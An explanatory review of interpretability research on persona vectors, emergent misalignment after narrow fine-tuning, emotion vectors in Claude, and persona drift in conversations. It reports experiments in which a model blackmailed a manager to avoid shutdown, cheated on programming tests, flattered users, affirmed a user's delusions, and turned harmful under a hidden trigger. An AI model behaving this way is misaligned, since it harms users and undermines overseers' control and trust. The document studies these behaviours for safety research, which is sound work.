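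Chen and colleagues worked with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They checked the vectors by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. Adding the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. They also extracted vectors for optimism and apathy, which are closer to what psychologists mean by temperament, but studied them less.

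System prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, also affect the vectors. Chen and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The trait's vector was more active before replies that showed the trait, so a researcher could predict the tone of a reply before the model wrote any of it.

One of their fine-tuning datasets contained wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Models trained on it became more evil and sycophantic and made up more facts. The researchers could predict fairly well which traits a dataset would produce, before training on it, by measuring how strongly it activated each vector. They then applied the method to a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the conversations with the highest scores for a trait showed more of it than models trained on a random selection, and those trained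 on the lowest-scoring conversations usually showed less. The method still worked after another language model had removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait.

A successful prediction is better evidence than a correlation found afterwards, because the prediction could have failed. But *Where is the Mind?* points out that the three vectors, which *Persona vectors* treats as separate traits, shift together during fine-tuning. A rise along the evil vector may therefore partly reflect a rise in sycophancy.

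### Steering during training

Subtracting the persona vector while a model runs reduces a bad trait the model has already acquired, but Chen and colleagues found that this also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector only during training worked better. Models trained this way mostly kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss of knowledge. Anthropic compares the procedure to a vaccine.

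It may seem strange that adding evil during training prevents it. Suppose that the training examples fit best when the model is at position $T$ along the vector. The model starts at 0, the researcher adds $c$, and training has to supply the rest:

$$\Delta = T - c$$

After training, the researcher stops adding $c$, and the model stays at $\Delta$. With $T = 5$ and no steering, the model ends at 5. If the researcher adds 5 during training, the model has nothing left to learn along this direction and ends at 0. If the researcher subtracts 5, the model has to learn 10 to compensate and ends at 10, which is worse than with no steering.

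An experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt fits the last case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size lowered misalignment instead. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

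When Chen and colleagues penalised movement along the persona vector during training, the model acquired the trait through other directions. A persona vector can therefore be a good measure of a trait without being the only direction through which a model can acquire it.

### The toxic persona feature

To extract a persona vector, researchers have to choose the trait first, so they may miss a change they did not think to look for. Wang and colleagues started with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and searched for whatever had changed. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of a very large set. Each feature has its own direction. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from text of the kind GPT-4o saw in its original training. They then compared the models in four steps:

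1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on their 44 test prompts and recorded how active each feature was on average.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. They also subtracted the ten from the misaligned models and checked that the misalignment fell.
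4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

Wang and colleagues called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It ranked only tenth by increase in activity, which is why the steering step matters. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a chatbot's safeguards by asking it to play a character. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain. The feature's change in activity separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones.

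The feature was also clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose above zero once a quarter of the health examples or three quarters of the code examples were bad. A change in disposition can therefore be measured inside a model before it is strong enough to show in a few hundred answers.

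Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of bad behaviour to the characters a model can imitate. While learning to predict human writing, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. When it is then trained on bad car advice, making a malicious character more active is an easy way to make the bad replies more probable. That character also has opinions about money and politics, so the bad behaviour spreads to those subjects. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, referred to a "bad boy persona" after being rewarded for insecure code.

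There seems to be more than one such character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm and satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features led to errors. Models trained on obviously terrible advice had a more active sarcasm feature than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they gave more absurd answers. The existence of several characters would help explain why two models with the same overall misalignment score can behave so differently. The behaviours that rose together in EMERGE may have a few overlapping causes.

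### Features that fine-tuning weakens

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, reports the same comparison for the features that became less active. The largest decrease was in a feature associated with clear, practical explanations, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature. In chats, it is most active on the marker just before the first word of the assistant's reply. Steering the misaligned models with this feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in all of them, and less than 1% of their answers were incoherent. Further training on a small number of correct replies also largely removes the misalignment.

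Weakening these protective features in the original GPT-4o mostly had a limited effect. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to activate the toxic persona and separately suppress the assistant persona. If the two personas were opposite ends of one scale, weakening the assistant should have made the model toxic.

Two of the ten features that best restored good behaviour are more closely related to emotion. One is most active on sad news, including notices full of grief and remorse, and the other on supportive advice from people who have been through the same thing. Training on bad advice weakened both. This is a rare hint that narrow fine-tuning changes something emotional as well as what the model recommends. The evidence is tentative because the labels describe the texts that activate the features, and a model that writes fewer solemn sentences would also show a decrease.

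### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already represents, that character should be detectable before fine-tuning. Nadaf tested this by giving the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's activations on the reply therefore had to come from the description of the speaker.

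Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including code and sport. In each, the four directions that best captured the difference formed a *subspace*, a small region of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. The model therefore represented the reckless speaker similarly whatever the topic. The shared part overlapped by only 0.18 with a subspace built from differences in writing style, so style alone does not explain the similarity.

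The next step was to remove or add the subspace. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, removal replaces the activations $x$ with

$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x$$

The removal sets the model's position along those directions to zero and changes nothing else. If training subtracted a fixed amount instead, the model could compensate by learning a larger value along the same directions, but the removal deletes any value the model learns there.

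| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers | With random directions instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, at increasing strength | 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Subspace removed only after fine-tuning | About a third lower | Almost unchanged |

At the highest of these strengths, the original model gave more misaligned answers than the fine-tuned one, even though it was never trained on bad advice. The random controls matter because removing or adding anything could disturb a model. But the model may normally use the removed directions more heavily than the random ones, so removing them may have been more disruptive than the control.

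The removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on. Its score for giving bad advice in the training subject fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf had required that score to stay within 5 points of the original, and acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, not just its tendency to become one. The two scores came from the same grading scale, so they were likely to fall together anyway. The experiment shows that broad misalignment did not form without these directions, but leaves open whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad change.

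All these results come from one model and one fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning on insecure code had little effect on that model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version of the same code. The difference that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o was therefore missing or reversed.

Nadaf started from a finished chat model, so the subspace could have formed during the original training on text or during the later training that made the model an assistant. Evidence from another model makes the earlier origin more plausible. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors extracted early in the original training of OLMo-3-7B still steered the same traits in the finished chat model.

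### Temporary and lasting causes of the same activations

Griffiths requires a mood to be one of several modes a model moves between, and the toxic persona partly meets this condition. A user can activate the persona for one conversation by asking GPT-4o to play a certain character, but fine-tuning makes it more active in every conversation.

*Personality Vector* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, between the activations of Llama-3.1-8B given a personality by fine-tuning and those of the same model given one by a written instruction. As the model answered a personality questionnaire, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, stayed above 0.90 in every layer. Activations for the same question tend to be similar anyway, so this figure is weaker evidence than it looks, but the instruction and the training still seem to have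 had much the same effect inside the model.

A single reading of the activations therefore cannot distinguish a temporary state from a lasting one, just as a single reading could not distinguish Ana's bad mood from Ben's normal level. The researcher also has to clear the context and measure again.

However, activations can help separate a changed baseline from changed reactivity. *Where is the Mind?* points out that a simple adapter can learn to add the same vector at every step. If that vector lies along a persona direction, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering the model permanently in that direction.

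A rank-1 adapter adds the term $\gamma B(Ax)$, which always points along the single column $B$, but its size depends on the text through the number $Ax$. Suppose $B$ points along a direction for hostility. If $Ax$ is about the same for every message, the adapter has raised the model's baseline hostility. If $Ax$ is near zero for a friendly message and large for an insult, the adapter has made the model more reactive. Most real adapters have a higher rank and act in many layers, so a single fine-tune can do both.

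The results so far suggest that fine-tuning changes activations partly by a constant amount and partly in ways that depend on the text. In the model trained on risky financial advice, part of the change was the same even on unrelated text, as a new baseline would be. But *Personality Vector* found no significant change in its personality-trained models' activations on mathematics problems. A shift can therefore affect many social situations without being the same everywhere, just as an irritable accountant may still add up figures in the usual way.

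A change of persona can also alter what a model reacts to. *Where is the Mind?* describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction that represents how much a model favours a task. With the default assistant persona, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly for writing a fraudulent email. With an evil persona, it became strongly active for the fraudulent email. The mechanism for preferring one task to another stayed the same, but the preferences changed. In Cloninger's terms, this is a change of character more than of temperament.

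*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. A vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore measure that trait less accurately once fine-tuning has turned the model into a different character.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Evil, sycophancy and hallucination are mostly matters of conduct, so researchers need directions for emotions to find out whether a model has anything like an affective baseline. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted directions for 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a lost scholarship, in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories,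 starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed from the results any directions that were prominent in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The vectors respond to what a text means, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user writes cheerfully that a dose of Tylenol has taken away all their pain and asks how to get more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active just before Claude's reply.

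The arrangement of Claude's vectors resembles the one psychologists find for human emotions. The vectors differ mainly along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. A second dimension, from calm to intense, correlates at 0.66. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports the same pleasantness dimension in two small open models, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found it in a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had not been trained as an assistant. The intensity result was less stable in that model, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

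Steering with the vectors changes behaviour that has little to do with tone. In one scenario, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be shut down and that the manager responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" reduced it to 0%. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" subtracted and about 70% of the time with it added.

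In some of those runs, Claude cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing, so a researcher who judged its affect by tone would have missed the cause. Adding the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. This fits the Oxford experiment, in which models trained to be warm agreed more often with false beliefs.

A state that makes someone more likely both to cheat and to threaten people is like a mood in that it affects different kinds of behavior. But in these experiments, the researchers set the vector's level themselves and held it fixed. Whether Claude has anything like a mood depends on how the vectors behave when nobody is steering them.

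### Emotions that follow the text

Without intervention, the activity of the emotion vectors changes quickly. Sofroniew and colleagues measured it at the end of a user's message and again at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. They chose messages in which the user's feelings should differ from Claude's, such as one from an excited user who has put all their retirement savings into cryptocurrency. The two readings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The reading at the colon predicted the emotional content of Claude's reply better (0.87) than the reading at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

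The vectors track the emotion that matters for the next few words, whoever has it. When a text describes one person as calm and a friend as anxious, the vector for each person's emotion becomes active again when the text returns to that person. Claude also doesn't seem to have a separate set of vectors for its own emotions. It has one representation for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's, and it uses both for users, assistants and fictional characters.

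Some emotional influence carries over. In another test, a user wrote that their marriage had been going really well in one version and really badly in the other, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stayed somewhat more active throughout the party description when the marriage was going well, and the difference became large again just before the reply. A person who has had good news also tends to see the next thing in a better light, but Claude still has the good news in its context and can attend to it whenever it becomes relevant.

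### The search for a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a state that stays active even when it has no bearing on the next words. They generated dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions. Some characters expressed the emotion, some hid it, and others talked about a neutral topic, wrote a story or discussed other people. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the character's emotion from the model's activations.

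The classifier was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time when the character was discussing a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, its directions were barely active, and the passages that activated them most had little emotional content. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. Testing it on new dialogues of the same kind could not have revealed this, because those dialogues would have contained the same quirks.

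The failed search does not rule out a lasting state. The model might represent such a state in a more complicated way than as a direction, or store it in the cached values from earlier in the conversation and retrieve it when needed. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that what looks like a steady emotion across a conversation may be the same emotion arising again at each step.

How much this result counts against moods in language models depends on the theory of mood. In the running-average models, some quantity carries the effect of recent events from one moment to the next. In a language model, the text can carry that effect, because the model can recompute the emotional situation from it at every token. On the dispositional accounts, a mood doesn't have to be active all the time. The result counts most against the idea that a language model has a constant inner feeling, whatever it is writing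 about.

Training can shift a model's disposition by changing its weights, without creating a continuously active emotional state. If training changes how easily each emotion arises, the model can be gloomier in every conversation even though no gloomy signal persists from one sentence to the next.

### How post-training changed Claude's emotion profile

Sofroniew and colleagues then compared Claude before and after *post-training*, the process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They gave both versions neutral prompts and emotionally challenging ones, including lavish praise, a message from a lonely user who had cut off their family, and a question about how Claude feels about being replaced. They measured the same emotion vectors in both versions at the colon before the reply.

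After post-training, emotion vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active, while "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" were less active. Overall, activity shifted towards less pleasant and less intense emotions. When told that it was basically perfect, the model replied before post-training that it was flattered but had flaws. After post-training, it replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

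Training shifted the emotions' activity similarly on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 across the emotions. An emotion that became more active when the user asked for something ordinary generally also became more active when the user asked about Claude's replacement.

This resembles a changed baseline. In the equation used for Ana and Ben, an individual's affect just after an event is $b + \kappa e$ if they start at their baseline. If training changes both the baseline and the reactivity, the same event produces a difference of

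$$\Delta m = \Delta b + \Delta\kappa\, e$$

With a neutral prompt, $e$ is close to 0, so only the change in baseline remains. If post-training had changed only the baseline, each emotion would have shifted by the same amount on both kinds of prompt.

The shifts were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts. A correlation does not show this, because it compares the shapes of two patterns and ignores their size. For example, suppose that "brooding" rises by 2 on neutral prompts and 3 on challenging ones, while "playful" falls by 4 and 6. The pattern is the same, but the shifts are 1.5 times as large on challenging prompts. In the equation, the extra 1 for "brooding" would be the $\Delta\kappa\, e$ term, a change in how strongly the model reacts.

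The extra shift has other possible explanations. Developers train assistants specifically to handle flattery, lonely users and questions about being an AI, so Claude may have learned a sober way to answer these questions without becoming more reactive to upsetting events in general. The two versions may also interpret an event differently. A raw model has little reason to treat a question about replacing Claude as concerning itself, so the question may be a milder event for it.

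The published examples fit a lower baseline at least as well as they fit greater reactivity. Claude became gloomier about both being praised and being replaced, whereas a model that had become more reactive in general should have become happier about a pleasant event like praise.

The measurements don't show how long Claude's profile would stay disturbed after an upsetting message, which is the persistence $\varphi$ in the equation, because each is a single reading taken before a single reply. A researcher could measure persistence by following an insult with several turns of ordinary conversation and recording the vectors before each reply.

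### Whether other models shift in the same way

Post-training does not make every model broodier. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) compared raw and assistant versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The arrangement of the emotion vectors hardly changed, which supports using one set of vectors to measure a model before and after training. The average activity of the 171 vectors on neutral dialogues was also very similar, with correlations above 0.99 between the two versions at every size.

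Much of that agreement came from what all the dialogues had in common. After Hollowell subtracted each model's average activations, the correlation stayed high for the smallest and largest models (0.83 and 0.95) but disappeared for the middle one (−0.12). A near-perfect correlation between raw readings can therefore hide differences in how two versions of a model respond to particular conversations.

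The small shifts varied with model size. In the largest Gemma 2, nostalgia, regret, guilt and reflectiveness were among the emotions that fell most, whereas "reflective" had risen in Claude. Resignation, docility, indifference and several kinds of anxiety were among those that rose most. The shifts in Gemma were at most weakly related to those in Claude. Hollowell used different prompts from those used for Claude and measured at different points in the text, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the results give no reason to think that training a model to be an assistant has one typical effect on its emotional profile. The brooding tendency more likely reflects how Anthropic trained Claude.

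Both studies concern the whole of post-training, which uses far more data than the few thousand examples of a narrow fine-tune and aims to change the model's behaviour in every kind of conversation, so its broad effects are unsurprising. The raw model is also an awkward starting point, because it has no settled character and writes as whatever assistant the text suggests. The difference between it and the finished Claude therefore partly reflects the model gaining a character, whereas the car-advice model was already an assistant with an established manner before fine-tuning changed it.

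Neither study measured emotion vectors before and after narrow fine-tuning. Someone could do so with an open model by extracting the vectors from the original, training one copy on bad car advice and another on good car advice, and giving all three models the same neutral, kind and insulting messages. If the bad-advice model differed from the others by the same amount on every message, its emotional baseline would have changed. If it differed only after the insults, its reactivity would have changed. If it recommended robbing a bank but its emotion vector activations stayed the same, its character would have changed but not its affect.

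## Experiments on what strengthens, suppresses or reverses the shift

Ordinary use doesn't change the car-advice model's weights, but its dispositional shift need not be the same in all circumstances, because the same weights can produce quite different behaviour on different text. This variation is compatible with a temperament, since someone can be shy at parties and talkative at home for forty years. It counts as a mood only if the person responds differently to the same situation depending on what has happened recently.

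### Triggers and system prompts

Betley and colleagues repeated their insecure-code experiment with a trigger, a marker in the prompt that switches on a trained behaviour. In the training data, the code was insecure only when the request contained the marker. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the marker was present but rarely did so without it, so a tester who did not know about the marker would probably have missed the problem.

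This shift affects answers on many subjects, but it needs no earlier messages to trigger it, because the marker works in the first message of a new conversation. The marker also gives no information about whether trouble is likely, so the shift would not be a mood on Price's account. It is more like a lifelong fear of public speaking, which shows only when the person has to give a speech.

Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, which can similarly tie a behaviour to a context. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a behaviour learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, to reason briefly, to flatter users or to cheat on programming tests. The goblin behaviour comes from a real case in which OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona, and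 its chatbot began to mention goblins in other conversations too. For each behaviour, the researchers trained 15 copies of each model under different system prompts, 120 copies in all, and tested each copy under its own prompt and others.

They measured how closely a behaviour stayed tied to its training prompt:

$$\text{narrowness} = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \bar B_{\text{other prompts}}$$

Here $B$ is how often or how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of replies under its training prompt and 10% under the other prompts has a narrowness of 50 points. If it mentions them in 60% of replies under every prompt, its narrowness is 0.

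Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their values with no added system prompt. The further a prompt moved them, the more the behaviour trained under it was confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all personas share an underlying default persona. Training under a prompt close to the default would change this shared persona, so the behaviour would appear under every prompt, while training under a distant prompt would mostly change one role.

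They then tested the explanation by moving a prompt closer to the default. They trained a model to answer ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no added prompt, which cut the distance between the prompt and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they later trained the model to cheat on programming tests under the same prompt, the narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training. Making two unrelated prompts more alike did not reliably reduce narrowness.

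A system prompt can also suppress a shift that training has already produced, though not always completely. Qwen3-4B accepted no harmful requests before fine-tuning and all of them afterwards. With a system prompt that told it to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2%, while the original accepted none. A malicious prompt raised the original model's acceptance rate to 76.1%. The prompts changed both models' behaviour from different starting points, as one would expect if training had changed the baseline and the prompt were part of the present situation.

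Developers have some control over how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in how the model responds under its default prompt. Without the penalty, a Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With it, the figures were 61% and 4.5%. The model trained with the penalty has learned a role rather than a general tendency, so only the one trained without it is a good candidate for a changed temperament. The study used only fixed system prompts. The researchers leave open whether contexts that build up over several turns work the same way, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of recent conversation history.

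### Weaker anchoring to assigned roles

Harmful fine-tuning may also change how well a model keeps to a role. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four families of models answer a questionnaire of 30 questions about moral values while playing each of 100 characters. Every model answered each question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the original models with copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code.

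The answers became more extreme after insecure training. The original GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers, the secure version in 48% and the insecure version in 73%. The characters' average answers also moved 70% further apart, on average, across the four families.

The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente define robustness as the inverse of the typical spread among a character's ten answers to the same question. It fell by 75% after insecure training, so the spread roughly quadrupled. But it also fell by 60% after secure training, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. The harmful content seems to have made the inconsistencies larger. The secure models' answers mostly varied by one point, whereas the insecure GPT-4o gave answers at least four points apart for 109 of its 3,000 combinations of character and question. The secure version did this for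 2 combinations and the original for none.

A lookup task gave some evidence that GPT-4o was not simply failing to follow instructions. The model had to report which number a small table assigned to a letter, using the same answer format as the questionnaire, and all three versions were right 300 times out of 300. In one of the Qwen models, the activations for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer directions after insecure training, especially in the last layers. The model may therefore distinguish less finely between characters, as well as having a darker default character.

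When a character answers 1 and then 5, the difference comes from the random choice of words, because these models answered the same question from the same starting text each time, whereas a moody person's answers differ because something has happened in between. The instability is a lasting property of the fine-tuned model, and on these measurements it is unrelated to recent events.

### Drift within a conversation

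A model's persona can also shift during a single conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in three ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its activations. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average when the model answered normally, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high position on this axis means the model is behaving like its default assistant.

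The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed close to the default during coding and writing tasks but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Qwen gradually went from hedged remarks about its own awareness to calling the user, whose relatives were worried, a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

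The model's position on the axis mostly tracked the user's latest message, although the shift looks rather like a mood that builds up. The researchers converted each message into numbers representing its meaning and used them to predict the model's next position. The predictions accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. If each message had pushed the persona a little further from wherever it already was, the message should have predicted the movement better.

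The analysis doesn't rule out an influence from earlier turns. Someone who is discussing grief usually goes on discussing it, so the latest message also reflects much of the earlier conversation. For more direct evidence, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a character and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, the instruction to play the character was still in the context and may also have affected compliance.

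The drift can also reverse. In another conversation, a user persuaded Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it kept answering harmful questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, and the model's position gradually returned to the assistant range. When the user next asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. Familiar tasks restored the assistant persona, so this isn't evidence that the altered persona would have faded without them.

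To prevent the drift, Lu and colleagues set a lower limit on the model's position along the axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the limit, the procedure replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\,0)$$

Suppose the limit is 5. If the model's position is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If its position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the procedure adds 2 along the axis and brings the model back to 5. Steering would push the model by the same amount in both cases.

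Suitable limits in several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of ability. In replays of the troubling conversations, the models hedged more about AI awareness and encouraged isolated users to spend time with other people.

None of these models had undergone narrow fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning might make a model start every conversation further from the assistant end of the axis, which would be a change of baseline, or it might make the model drift more easily from the usual starting point. Measuring the bad-advice models along the same axis over 15 turns would distinguish these possibilities.

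### An agent with an explicit mood variable

A developer can also give a model a mood-like variable deliberately. For *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) built a program around a small language model that stores the agent's affect as three numbers, the most important of which is valence, or pleasantness. After each turn, a word-based sentiment analyser estimates the affect of the latest exchange, and the program updates the stored numbers and describes them in the next prompt. With $a_t$ as the stored affect, $\hat a_t$ as the latest estimate and $u_t$ as the speed at which affect is changing, the rule is

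$$u_{t+1} = \mu u_t + (1-\mu)(\hat a_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}$$

The constant $\mu$ sets the inertia. At 0.95, affect keeps moving in its current direction and is slow to turn around.

All versions of the agent went through the same 25-turn philosophical conversation, which became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan counted an agent as recovered when its valence became positive after its lowest point.

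| Version | What happened to valence | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No stored affect | Stayed near zero | 0 of 5 |
| Stored affect, μ = 0 | Fell slightly, then rose | 5 of 5 |
| Stored affect, μ = 0.8 | Fell further, then rose above its starting level | 5 of 5 |
| Stored affect, μ = 0.95 | Fell furthest and stayed low | 0 of 5 |

The contrast between the first two versions is weaker than it appears in the last column. Without stored affect, the agent never clearly became upset, so it had little to recover from. The two versions that recovered did so at turn 14, when the user became conciliatory, so the experiment doesn't show whether their affect would have faded during neutral conversation.

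When $\mu = 0$, the rule reduces to $a_{t+1} = \hat a_t$, so the program stores only the latest estimate. Any longer-lasting effect had to pass through the conversation, because the program described the stored affect in the prompt, that description influenced the reply, and the reply influenced the next estimate.

Mood and temperament are still unusually easy to tell apart in this agent, because the stored valence is its mood and $\mu$ is part of its temperament. All four versions used the same model weights, so the difference in temperament came from the surrounding program. A fine-tuned model without such a program has no separate variable for recent events to change, and its history can affect it only through the text.

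### Reversal by further training

In an ordinary model, a change outlasts the conversation only if the weights change, and further training can quickly remove a harmful shift. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After they trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they instead used a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% were misaligned.

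The reversal was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to have removed the broad shift more thoroughly than the insecure coding that caused it.

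*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three open models. Researchers used 12 kinds of data to produce 12 misaligned versions of each model, then retrained each version separately on 12 kinds of good data. Misalignment was low after most kinds of retraining, whether or not the good data resembled the data that had caused the misalignment.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on one task reduced the misalignment caused by two harmful datasets, but not the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. The two datasets had made the models worse at that task, while the medical advice had made them better at it. The researchers suspect that corrective training works partly by restoring abilities that the harmful training damaged.

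Some of the speed of realignment may also be an artefact of example length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They tested one model and mainly one dataset, but the result is a good reason to check example length before concluding that a few examples can restore a model's character.

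### Why a shift can reverse and still leave a trace

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that good behaviour is as easy to reverse as bad. They trained small models in one direction and then in the other, and the models quickly returned to roughly where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted. The researchers explain this with a "rebound force", which in the simplest version of their theory is

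$$F = -p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_j b_j^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives a good reply, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the probabilities of each possible next token in good and bad replies, respectively. A negative $F$ pushes the model towards bad replies, and a positive $F$ pushes it towards good ones. The sums measure how similar the replies are to one another. A sum is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens and 0.1 for ten.

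Suppose a model gives good replies 90% of the time and its bad replies are varied, with a sum of 0.1. If its good replies are formulaic, with a sum of 0.5, then $F = -0.45 + 0.01 = -0.44$. If they are as varied as the bad ones, $F = -0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$. The theory therefore predicts that training on formulaic examples is easier to undo. In the experiments, models that had learned safety from stock refusals did lose it faster, even when the later training consisted of general instructions unrelated to safety. Nobody can measure the force directly in a model of this size, so the experiments test only the overall pattern.

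The rebound happens only while someone is training the model. The weights don't change between training runs, so despite its name, the rebound doesn't resemble a mood wearing off.

Huang and colleagues also trained a model, reversed the effect until its score was close to the original, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model learned in the last round. The same happened with harmful advice and with positive or negative film reviews, which are closer to a change of emotional tone. Two models that behave alike can therefore differ in how easily further training would change them.

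*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes another lasting effect of repeated training. Over several rounds of alternating harmful and corrective training, a Llama 3.1 model was less unsafe after each successive harmful stage and more unsafe after each successive corrective stage, until both scores settled. Both stages used the same questions with the preferred answers swapped, but the corrective stage did not simply undo the harmful one.

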